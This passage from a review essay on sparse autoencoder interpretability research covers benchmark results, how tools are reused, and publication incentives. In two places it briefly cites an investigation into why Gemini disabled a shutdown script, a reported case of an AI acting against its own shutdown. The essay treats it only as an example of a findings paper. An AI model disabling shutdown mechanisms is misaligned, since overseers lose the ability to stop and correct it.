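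*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from an engineer's point of view. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, along with probes that used 16 or 128 SAE latents. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and applies it to new data. By their test, SAEs are useful if this practitioner does better with SAE probes among the options than without them.

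With plenty of training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new data would be slightly worse. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a few meaningful latents might stop a probe from learning chance patterns in the training data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and made one answer as rare as 5%, but SAE probes still brought no gain on average. An ordinary linear probe did better than the SAE probe when they mislabelled some training examples or tested on altered text, such as prompts in another language.

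With dozens of SAEs to choose from, one will beat the ordinary probe on the test data by luck, just as the best of ten equally good variants looks better than the standard SAE. The imaginary practitioner is a good safeguard because having to choose on separate data removes that advantage.

Sae-probes, the metric Chanin found most reliable, uses the same 113 tasks as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. These tasks can show, with very little noise, that one SAE beats another, but they also show that an ordinary probe would usually have been a better choice than either. Whether the results encourage or discourage a new variant therefore depends on which baselines the author has to report. In 2025, ICML reviewers accepted both SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a largely negative result about them.

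### AxBench and the scores that followed

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the same kind of comparison for steering. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using a public list of labels for SAE latents. Each method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

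score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any part makes the whole score zero. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores a request for a recipe therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This rule matters because strong steering tends to make a model talk about the concept instead of answering the question.

The benchmark also tests whether a method can detect the concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

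| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, introduced with AxBench | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
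| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to mention the bridge worked far better than steering with any SAE. Subtracting average activations, as in the France and Italy example, also beat SAEs on both tests. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs did worse partly because of their labels, which were written by an automatic system and are sometimes shallow or wrong. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised the detection score to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept will not necessarily work for steering.

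The benchmark was a real test because it included prompting and fine-tuning, which did better than the methods that steer through activations. But the paper introducing it also added a new method, ReFT-r1, which did best among those activation-based methods.

Two later papers report higher steering scores for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a latent was active mostly on posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball" and steered with it. On Gemma 2 9B, these latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting still did better.

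The scores are not directly comparable because the concepts differ and seem easier. Prompting also scored higher on them than in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench was unfair because it used one steering strength for every concept, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen do have evidence that better labels matter. SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears. They also found that the judge gave zeros to some answers that plainly contained the concept.

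The more interesting result in their paper is a finding about the latents rather than a score. They had filtered the latents by an estimate of how much each one affects the model's output, but the results were only modestly worse without this filter. Latents chosen purely because they were active on baseball posts also tended to make the model write about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as controlled damage to a model, poorly suited to products but useful for confirming what a latent represents.

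In the other paper, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed choosing latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. On AxBench's scale, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. In AxBench itself, prompting had scored about 0.7 and 1.07 on those models, but with different concepts.

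Part of the gain comes from changing the test. Wang and colleagues took the concepts from each SAE's own latents, so dropping the latents that steer badly also drops their concepts. Knowing that some other latent steers well doesn't help a developer who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The abstract also reports a 52.52% improvement over the best earlier method of selecting latents, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. The average scores imply an improvement of about 30%.

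### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. Many papers on SAE variants rely on a similar assumption when they present interpretability scores as evidence of usefulness. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE types and six sparsity levels, and scored them for interpretability with SAEBench and for steering with AxBench.

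They compared the SAEs using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in which the interpretability and steering scores agree on the better SAE minus the share in which they disagree. τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and absent among the least sparse. When they kept only the latents that steered best, τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

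An interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to which SAE will steer well. The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.298, because random noise in either score lowers the measured correlation, and Chanin's audit gives reason to expect noise.

This study counts in favour of shared benchmarks. Wang and colleagues checked an assumption that other researchers had relied on, using two tests they hadn't designed, so they could not shape the scores to suit their hypothesis. Chanin's audit was also possible because the code and metrics were public. Mistakes are much harder for others to find when researchers each evaluate their SAEs in their own way.

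### When a good score requires knowing something about a model

One way to judge a benchmark is to see how well a method scores without looking inside the model. On AxBench's detection test, counting words scored 0.914 and the best SAE latent scored 0.917. Word counting uses no information about Gemma, so the SAE's score can't by itself show that it revealed something about Gemma. Prompting, which also doesn't look inside the model, scored highest on steering. AxBench is a good test of control, and a developer choosing a tool should take it seriously, but its scores are weak evidence of which method gives the best understanding of the model.

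RAVEL is harder to pass without such knowledge. To change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the city's language, a researcher has to find the part of the activations that the model uses for the country and not for the language. But a high score doesn't show that the SAE's training is responsible, because some partly random SAEs also do well on similar tests.

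The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, is the same kind of test as RAVEL. According to Orgad and colleagues, it compares methods on two problems that previously had no common test: finding the components of a model that carry out a task, and finding where a model represents a particular quantity it uses in its computation. In the capitals example, the first problem would be to find the layers that turn "France" into "Paris", and the second would be to find where the activations represent which country the sentence is about. To do well on either problem, a method has to produce something close to a finding.

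SAEBench's other metrics mostly reward SAE variants. They can still be useful for choosing between SAEs if authors train each design several times, report leads larger than the noise and include an ordinary probe in the comparison. A paper that did all three would give a reviewer good grounds to believe its variant is better, but it still wouldn't have to contain any fact about a language model.

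Even an excellent benchmark ranks only methods. The study of how Gemma 2 recognises familiar names has no method to enter, and neither does the investigation of why Gemini disabled a shutdown script. If reviewers came to expect a benchmark result in every interpretability paper, methods papers would probably become more trustworthy, but papers like those two would become harder to publish.

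## Whether proposed tools are used again

A new SAE variant can lead a benchmark and still never appear in anyone else's research. Critics think most interpretability tools end up this way. How right they are depends on what counts as use, which could range from a passing citation to a working product.

### Four degrees of reuse

The weakest form of reuse is a citation as background. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites seven papers on SAE variants in one sentence as examples of designs that improved reconstruction, which shows only that its authors knew of them.

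Running a tool as a baseline takes more work. To test *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the interpretability of latents, researchers scored 36 ready-made SAEs of six types. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs of five types themselves for their study of interpretability and steering. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes scores for BatchTopK SAEs almost two years after that design appeared. A variant that researchers still use as a baseline has had some influence, but they could go on comparing variants for years without using any of them to study a model.

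A third form of reuse is answering a new question with the tool. The study of how Gemma 2 recognises familiar names is a clear example, because it used existing SAEs to learn something about hallucination. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) is a borderline case. It examines whether ready-made SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B still work after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to reduce the compute needed to run it. That question is new, but it is largely about SAEs.

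Finally, people outside interpretability may adopt a tool for their own purposes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Potts, mentions that Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for attributing an image classifier's decisions in 2013 and used it to find a classifier that was then the best on ImageNet. They applied their own method, so this is closer to a worked application than to reuse. Potts had no success story in AI safety as of August 2025. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals at any stage.

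### Citations in language research

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest citation study of interpretability. It starts with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, and adds the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, for a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier sorted the added papers by topic from their titles and abstracts. In two checks, it identified interpretability papers correctly 78% and 88% of the time. The researchers also surveyed 138 people in the field and annotated 556 papers from the network by hand.

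Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Among survey respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work. People with no interest in interpretability may have skipped the survey, but the citations also suggest that interpretability influences work on other topics.

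These figures mix all four degrees of reuse. Mosbach and colleagues found that other papers cite influential interpretability work mostly as background, less often for its methods and least often to compare results. To look for deeper influence, they examined 456 papers on other topics that the search engine Semantic Scholar marked as "highly influenced" by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of them proposed new methods. This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never affects how people build language systems.

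The study by Mosbach and colleagues is weaker evidence that people reuse interpretability tools, because it includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or function. Some of the new methods in its sample drew on a finding about why examples in a prompt help a model. Others, meant to reduce bias, cited datasets for measuring stereotypes. Neither group needed a new way of looking inside a model.

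The most-cited papers outside interpretability also cite interpretability work often. Semantic Scholar marked 22 of the top 50 as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the leading work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. Most survey respondents similarly thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Still, 22 out of 50 is a lot for a subfield that critics accuse of having little effect. An algorithm assigned the "highly influenced" label, so the count is rough and could be too high or too low.

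Among the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, 40% were mainly analyses and 26% proposed new methods. If new methods made up 77% of interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP, as they do in the machine learning sample of Moshkovitz and colleagues, analyses would be heavily overrepresented among the most-cited papers. But the two samples define the field differently, so checking this would require the actual share of methods papers among all interpretability papers at the two conferences.

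The study also provides little evidence about SAEs, because it starts from papers published by the end of 2023, when research on SAEs for language models had only just begun. Its starting set also leaves out papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as the company web pages and forums where much mechanistic interpretability research appears. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that some survey respondents named such work as an influence.

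### How practitioners choose a tool

Moshkovitz and colleagues supplemented their literature survey with a questionnaire. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability methods to describe a recent project. The respondents named 40 methods in total. The most popular kind was feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Twenty-four respondents had used it, and they named 16 different feature attribution techniques.

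Since 16 techniques shared 24 mentions, at least eight of them had only one user in the sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues see this as a sign that the field has no agreement on what works. It doesn't show that most tools go unused, because a technique that one person in 34 uses may have thousands of users worldwide. Finding 40 methods in so small a group suggests that many tools have some users. The survey started from users, so it can't show how many other methods nobody uses.

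The reasons people gave for their choices are more informative:

| Reason for choosing a method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Rigorous research backing | 29.4% |

Respondents could give several reasons. If these answers are typical, researchers are unlikely to choose a method with a slightly better score over one that comes with good software. Each new user also makes a method look like a safer choice to the next, so popular methods become more popular.

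Most respondents said the methods had helped, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful were probably more willing to answer. Also, 23.5% of respondents either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, so some of the reported help may have come from wrong explanations.

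### Ready-made SAEs

Software and documentation matter even more for SAEs than for attribution, because someone has to train an SAE before anyone can use it, and training can take a lot of computation and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the SAEs that Google DeepMind released that year for the Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill roughly 20,000 one-terabyte hard drives. The team released the set because the cost of training was limiting research outside companies.

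Other teams followed. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, and its subtitle refers to turning SAE latents into "development tools". The DeepMind team released a second set, *Gemma Scope 2*, even though it had given SAE research a lower priority. The set covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained it with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption.

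| Released set | Type of SAE | Did the same team help invent the type? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | Yes |
| Llama Scope | TopK, modified | No |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Matryoshka loss | Yes, through Nanda |
| Qwen-Scope | TopK | No |

At least three of the five variants in the earlier section on reconstruction error became the basis of a major release. TopK has the strongest record, because two teams that had no part in inventing it built on it. BatchTopK appears in smaller sets, including one for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. No set of comparable size uses gated SAEs, which now appear mainly in comparisons such as CE-Bench. But JumpReLU, which some of the same people developed, kept the idea of giving each latent its own cut-off. A count of papers that train gated SAEs would miss this influence.

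These five are among the best-known variants, so their record is not evidence about the average one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews many others, including designs that adjust the number of active latents to the complexity of the text and designs that arrange latents as parents and children. None of the large sets above uses either type of design.

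Their review of 138 studies also gives some idea of how much applied work there is. Of the 119 studies dated 2025 or 2026, 22 were mainly about the design of SAEs, 29 were about methods for describing and testing latents, and 68 were about something else, such as safety, reasoning, retrieval or speech. One of the applied projects removes information about which language a text is in, so that a search system can match documents by meaning across languages. Another uses latents to choose data for further training a model. Both have goals outside interpretability, but they are research projects and may never become products.

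Applied studies outnumber design studies by about three to one in this collection. This suggests that the field does more than make variants, but Lamsiyah and colleagues had reason to look for applications because they set out to connect SAEs with language tasks. In some of the applied studies, researchers also built new SAEs for their task instead of reusing a published design.

Many of the others rely on the released sets. The study of familiar names, AxBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and the pruning study all took their Gemma SAEs from Gemma Scope. Those SAEs use JumpReLU, but a researcher may have chosen them because she wants to study Gemma 2 and they are already trained, not because she prefers JumpReLU.

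The pruning study shows how little a user needs to know about a ready-made SAE. It describes Gemma Scope's training text as the Pile, a public text collection, and uses the Pile to train new SAEs for comparison. Lieberum and colleagues actually trained Gemma Scope on text like that used to train Google's first Gemma models. The new SAEs therefore differed from the ready-made ones in training data as well as in whether the model had been pruned.

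Shared software makes the sets easier to use. SAELens, an open library for training and analysing SAEs, can load a Gemma Scope SAE in a few lines of code, and its documentation uses one as the standard example. Neuronpedia, a website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets people look up a latent, read the text that activates it and steer with it in a browser. Users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors from more than 30 releases. The site also hosts the interface for a tool, released by Anthropic in 2025, that partly traces the steps a model takes towards an answer. Several of the newest releases it features are not SAEs, so the site may stay useful even if interest in SAEs declines.

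### What the download figures can show

The best available numbers are download counts for SAELens. The *sae-lens* page on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open software, recorded 2,577 monthly downloads in mid-2024, about two months after the tool's first release. By about April 2025, the site's list of SAE packages, *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, showed 16,800 a month. The *sae-lens* page on DepScope, another tracker, gives 18,241 a week at the start of May 2026, or about 79,000 a month.

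Downloads of SAELens rose roughly thirtyfold in two years, which is hard to explain without some growth in use. The count of 79,000 downloads can overstate the number of users, because automated systems often reinstall a package every time they test a program, and one researcher may install it on many machines.

Download counts may also understate how widely a library is used. In 2025, SAELens had 87 times as many monthly downloads as a rival library called dictionary-learning, but the two had similar numbers of stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code (313 and 253). Dictionary-learning had become available as a package only two months earlier, so many of its users had probably copied the code from GitHub, which doesn't add to the download count.

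These figures don't show which SAE variant people loaded, and neither do download counts on Hugging Face, which distributes most of the released sets. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file. A script that requests that file a hundred times adds a hundred downloads. Each count also covers a whole repository, which may hold hundreds of SAEs.

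### A count by variant

There seems to be no published count of how often people reuse each SAE variant. Most variants plausibly see little use, since so much applied work uses a few released sets of SAEs.

Counting how often SAE variants are reused would not be difficult. A researcher would list every variant proposed in a given year, including those in workshop papers and preprints, and collect the papers that cite each one over the next two years. They would exclude papers by the variant's own authors and record the highest degree of reuse in each remaining paper. They would also note whether the citing researchers trained the variant themselves or downloaded a released set, because only training it clearly involves choosing the variant. Lamsiyah and colleagues' public register of studies would be a good starting point because it has a field for the SAE each study used. Their published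 categories separate new designs from adopted ones but don't distinguish TopK from JumpReLU.

The most useful result would be the share of variants that outsiders had used at least once to answer a new question. The average number of uses per variant would mislead, because one variant from a popular set could raise it even if the others were never used.

Even a low rate of reuse might be normal. Mosbach and colleagues note that a handful of papers can attract most of a field's citations, so they compared random pairs of papers instead of totals. If four in five SAE variants went unused, defenders could reply that the same share of new designs goes unused in other parts of machine learning, and that nobody knew in advance which would succeed.

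This reply is reasonable, so the count needs comparison groups. One should be findings papers from the same year, scored by whether later researchers relied on the finding. If outsiders had built on 40% of the findings but only 20% of the variants, critics would have evidence that the field would gain from shifting some effort to findings. A study would need about 80 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. A second group, made up of new designs from another part of machine learning, would show whether SAE variants go unused more often than other inventions do.

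Unequal use also doesn't prove that the most used variants are the best. Nanda co-wrote the papers on four of the five well-known variants, and his team had the computing power to train thousands of SAEs and give them away. A better design from a student with one graphics card might have received only a few background citations. In the count, it would look like a tool nobody needed, even if it went unused because nobody had trained a large set of SAEs with it.

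## Whether publication incentives are the cause

A careful count might show that most SAE variants go unused, but it wouldn't explain why researchers keep proposing them. It is fairly clear that the wider field produces many methods, since Moshkovitz and colleagues found new ones in 77% of the explainability papers they sampled. Critics usually blame what conferences reward, but researchers could propose many methods even if reviewers had no preference for them, for example because methods are quicker to produce than findings or because the existing methods don't work.

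Orgad and colleagues put misaligned incentives first among several explanations for interpretability's lack of practical impact. They think these causes reinforce one another, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

### The incentive argument

The argument needs four premises:

1. Researchers' careers depend heavily on how many papers they get accepted.
2. Researchers can get more papers accepted per year by proposing methods than by establishing findings.
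3. Researchers respond to this difference, deliberately or not.
4. Without it, they would produce fewer methods and more findings.

The link between careers and accepted papers is the best supported of these, although much of the evidence comes from other fields. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures for junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Recruits hired in 2005 had published an average of 12.5 papers, compared with 22 for those hired in 2013.

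Economists have a standard account of how people respond when an employer rewards only part of their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

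One of their proofs concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worthless without care. The builder finds effort equally burdensome on either task. If the contract pays any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into finishing on time, because care earns him nothing. If it pays a fixed wage, he is still willing to do some work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he can divide it as the homeowner wishes. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

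In interpretability, lower reconstruction error resembles the builder's punctuality, and teaching readers something about a model resembles the builder's care. The comparison is imperfect because conferences accept findings papers and hiring committees count them, so findings earn some reward, while the builder's care earns none. The proof also assumes that the two tasks compete for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when work on one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measurable task gets stronger. If building a better SAE makes discoveries easier, rewarding SAE variants could lead to more findings too.

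### A year of work, with invented numbers

The strength of the incentive depends on how long each kind of paper takes and how often reviewers accept it. Published measurements of these seem not to exist for interpretability, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that in 12 months a researcher can write either three papers on SAE variants, each with a 30% chance of acceptance, or one and a half papers on findings about models, each with a 25% chance.

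| Invented scenario | Variant papers: expected acceptances | Findings papers: expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 × 0.30 = 0.9 | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 |
| Reviewers accept both kinds equally often | 3 × 0.30 = 0.9 | 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 |
| Both kinds take equally long | 3 × 0.30 = 0.9 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 |

For findings papers to match 0.9 acceptances, reviewers would have to accept 60% of them (0.9 ÷ 1.5), while the major conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. Most of the gap exists because findings papers take longer. Even if reviewers accepted both kinds of paper at the same rate, variants would still bring in twice as many acceptances.

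Reviewers' preferences matter even less when researchers can resubmit. A researcher who resubmitted every paper until a conference accepted it would publish twice as many papers by writing variants as by writing up findings, ignoring the time spent on revisions. Variants are also safer for someone who needs at least one acceptance. Over two years, she would have an 88% chance of getting one with six variant papers, compared with 58% with three findings papers.

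ICLR's scores suggest that reviewers value new findings about as much as new methods. Critics may therefore be wrong about what reviewers prefer, but they could still be right about publication incentives.

The example depends heavily on assuming that a findings paper takes twice as long. That is plausible for a study that traces a model's computation step by step, but not for every finding. The investigation of Gemini's shutdown script didn't require access to the model's activations. A fair comparison of SAE variants, however, can require training dozens of SAEs.

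The example also treats all acceptances as equally valuable. In the citation study by Mosbach and colleagues, analyses outnumbered new methods among the most-cited interpretability papers. A researcher who wants to be widely cited may face a different incentive from one who needs several acceptances before applying for jobs.

### Habits that spread without a plan

The incentive argument doesn't require researchers to choose projects by this kind of arithmetic, and few would say that they do. Smaldino and McElreath argue that publication can select for certain research practices, much as natural selection favors certain traits. For this to happen, practices must vary between laboratories, affect who succeeds, and spread to students or imitators.

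They tested this reasoning in a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and in the simplest version it can publish only positive results. A laboratory that takes less care tests more hypotheses but makes more mistakes:

false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

W is the chance of detecting a true effect, and e is effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. When W is 0.8, the false-positive rate is 5% at the starting effort of 75 and 67% at an effort of 1. By these formulas, a laboratory with an effort of 1 publishes almost nine times as many papers as one at the starting effort, and 88% of its published results are false, compared with 36% for the laboratory at the starting effort.

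In the simulation, old laboratories close, and the laboratories with the most publication credit tend to found new ones, which inherit their founders' level of effort with small random changes. Effort fell steadily, although no laboratory cheated or planned anything. When Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies replications and heavily penalised laboratories whose results failed to replicate, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

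*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (2018) reports a successful reproduction of the simulation. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real laboratories behave this way. Smaldino and McElreath's main real-world evidence, which they don't consider conclusive, is that studies in the behavioural and social sciences remained too small for decades to detect small effects reliably, despite repeated warnings.

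The simulation fits interpretability only loosely, because its careless laboratories succeed by publishing false results, while a paper on an SAE variant can be entirely correct. In both, though, practices spread if they produce more papers.

Inheritance from teacher to student is also too slow to explain the first variants. Four well-known variants appeared in 2024, a year after the baseline design and well before a new doctoral student could have graduated and trained students. Researchers can copy successful colleagues much faster, and Smaldino and McElreath include such imitation in their argument but not in their simulation.

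### Other explanations

Some researchers may build elaborate techniques because they enjoy it. Nanda's team describes a strong bias among interpretability researchers, themselves included, towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying methods. Such a bias would produce many methods even if conferences didn't reward them. But the team also thinks researchers are too fond of curiosity-driven science, which often produces findings. If the team is right about both, researchers' tastes explain the shortage of practical work better than they explain a preference for methods over findings.

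Another possible reason is that nobody knows the right answers about what is inside a language model, so researchers can't check their methods against them. Chanin writes that researchers instead make a small change to an SAE, compare proxy metrics and build on whichever version scores better. Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast this with deep learning in general, where researchers also invented methods before they had a theory, but could tell which ones worked from the accuracy of their predictions. Without such a clear signal, SAE researchers have no obvious point at which to stop refining.

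This overlaps with the incentive argument, because rewards distort effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only when some of the work is hard to measure. But it could also have an effect without publication incentives. A researcher with a permanent job and no interest in publishing would still need some number to judge whether a new SAE is better than the previous one.

Poor measurement can make findings harder to publish, too. In an online comment about why academics did so little mechanistic research, Nanda suggested that the work is often qualitative, fits badly with benchmarks, and has no agreed standard of quality. At the time, he knew of only a few mechanistic papers submitted to ICLR. He added that even academics who don't care about publishing have students who need papers, and that a good supervisor should probably discourage those students, within reason, from work that is much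 harder to publish. He was unsure of all this and hoped publishing was getting easier.

Publishing interpretability research has probably become easier. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 mechanistic interpretability papers across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. That total doesn't separate methods from findings, so findings may still be at a disadvantage.

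Image processing is a useful comparison because many of its benchmarks do have right answers. To test a method for sharpening pictures, researchers can shrink a good photograph, restore it, and compare the result with the original. Yet *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) describes a similar habit in that field, where researchers start with a fashionable model and a public dataset, improve the score, and only afterwards ask what problem they have solved.

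Qiu calls this a rational response to reusable code, standard datasets and short publication cycles, since studying the underlying problem takes more work at the start and its results are less predictable. If this description is accurate, the lack of right answers can't be the whole explanation. However, Qiu relies on experience and informal conversations instead of a survey. Qiu also thinks the benchmarks' right answers are often artificial, because real cameras don't lose detail the way a shrunken photograph does.

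Closed models and scarce computing power explain less than they might seem to. Outside researchers can neither study the internals of a company's closed model nor train SAEs on it, but they can do both with open models such as Gemma 2. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that reviewers across machine learning treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so small, sharp experiments get too little credit. That would hurt researchers with little computing power, but mainly because of what reviewers reward, so this is also an argument about incentives.

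The need to train SAEs could also have led researchers to write papers about methods. Before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, a researcher who wanted to study Gemma 2 with SAEs had to train them first, which gave her material for a paper about training SAEs. Tan, He and colleagues note in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) that released sets let researchers skip this step.

Many researchers also sincerely think the tools aren't good enough yet. Chanin takes the poor results of SAEs against ordinary probes as a reason to look for better designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, says it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches can deal with crucial failures that other methods handle badly. Some SAE variants fixed real defects, as Gated SAEs did with shrinkage.

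Researchers' sincere belief in their methods isn't evidence against the incentive argument, though. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that a tradition gains an advantage when its members believe the practices that get them published also serve science. A researcher who has built a career on SAE variants will probably believe in them, and so will many of her students.

### Company laboratories as a test

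If conferences cause researchers to favour new methods, the preference should be weaker where conferences matter less. Company researchers earn a salary even when reviewers reject their papers, which is fairly close to the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Their employers can also publish online without review. Yet Google DeepMind and OpenAI developed three of the best-known method variants of 2024.

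Anthropic's interpretability team sometimes posts collections of informal updates. It asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says it is unlikely ever to write papers about some of them. One of these updates, *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning* by Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly, describes two ways to score latents by how well Claude can predict when they will be active. The three researchers were working on a method for evaluating methods even though they had no reviewers to satisfy.

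Conference review therefore wasn't needed to produce the first wave of variants. When Nanda's team looked back on its slow progress in 2024, it blamed its choice of metrics, not pressure to publish. It also says it has a lot of freedom within Google to choose its research. This suggests that a convenient metric can influence what a team works on even when its members' next jobs don't depend on that metric.

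Comparing companies with universities doesn't isolate the effect of publication incentives, because company researchers also submit to conferences, some may want academic jobs later, and many learned their habits at universities. They also compete for attention online, where a graph showing an improvement is easy to share. Nobody seems to have counted what share of company papers propose methods, so these examples don't show whether companies favour methods less than universities do.

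Companies and universities may differ more in how quickly they change direction. The DeepMind team had deprioritized SAE research by March 2025, but other researchers were still proposing new variants in 2026. A salaried team can drop a topic within weeks, which is harder for a student who has built half a thesis on it. Incentives may therefore better explain why researchers keep producing variants than why they started. But the DeepMind team also had Google's own models and many other problems to turn to, and it didn't abandon SAEs entirely.

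### When AI agents do the work

AI agents are making variants much easier to produce. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes telling Claude to improve SAEs on an artificial benchmark with known features and leaving it to run overnight. By morning, the F1 score, which measures how accurately latents detect the true features, had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional help, Claude reached 0.97 within another day, as high as an ordinary probe trained on the right answers. Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. Bussmann replied that his own Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task two weeks earlier with a different technique.

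Chanin suspects that many of these gains come from over-optimising for one artificial model and won't all carry over to others. Agents can also try far more designs than people can, so they are more likely to find one that scores well by chance. On the SCR metric, the best of ten equally good variants would beat a single run of the standard SAE by about 0.012 on average, and the best of a hundred would beat it by about 0.020.

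Other researchers are building this kind of search into general systems. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system of coding agents for research. One of its tasks is on SAEs, and the main objective is a better curve of reconstruction against sparsity. The task sensibly requires the improvement to preserve the language model's behaviour and hold for two families of models, but the agents are still optimising the metric that the DeepMind team regretted relying on.

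Agents can also do some of the work behind findings, though less reliably. Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and asked them to find the best match for each among the 131,072 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test passages and compared candidates. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding latents that distinguish the concept from similar text (92.9 against 98.9), but their best steering score was only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' latents. They often misread their own measurements. Newer models may well do better, but identifying a latent is only one step towards a finding about a model.

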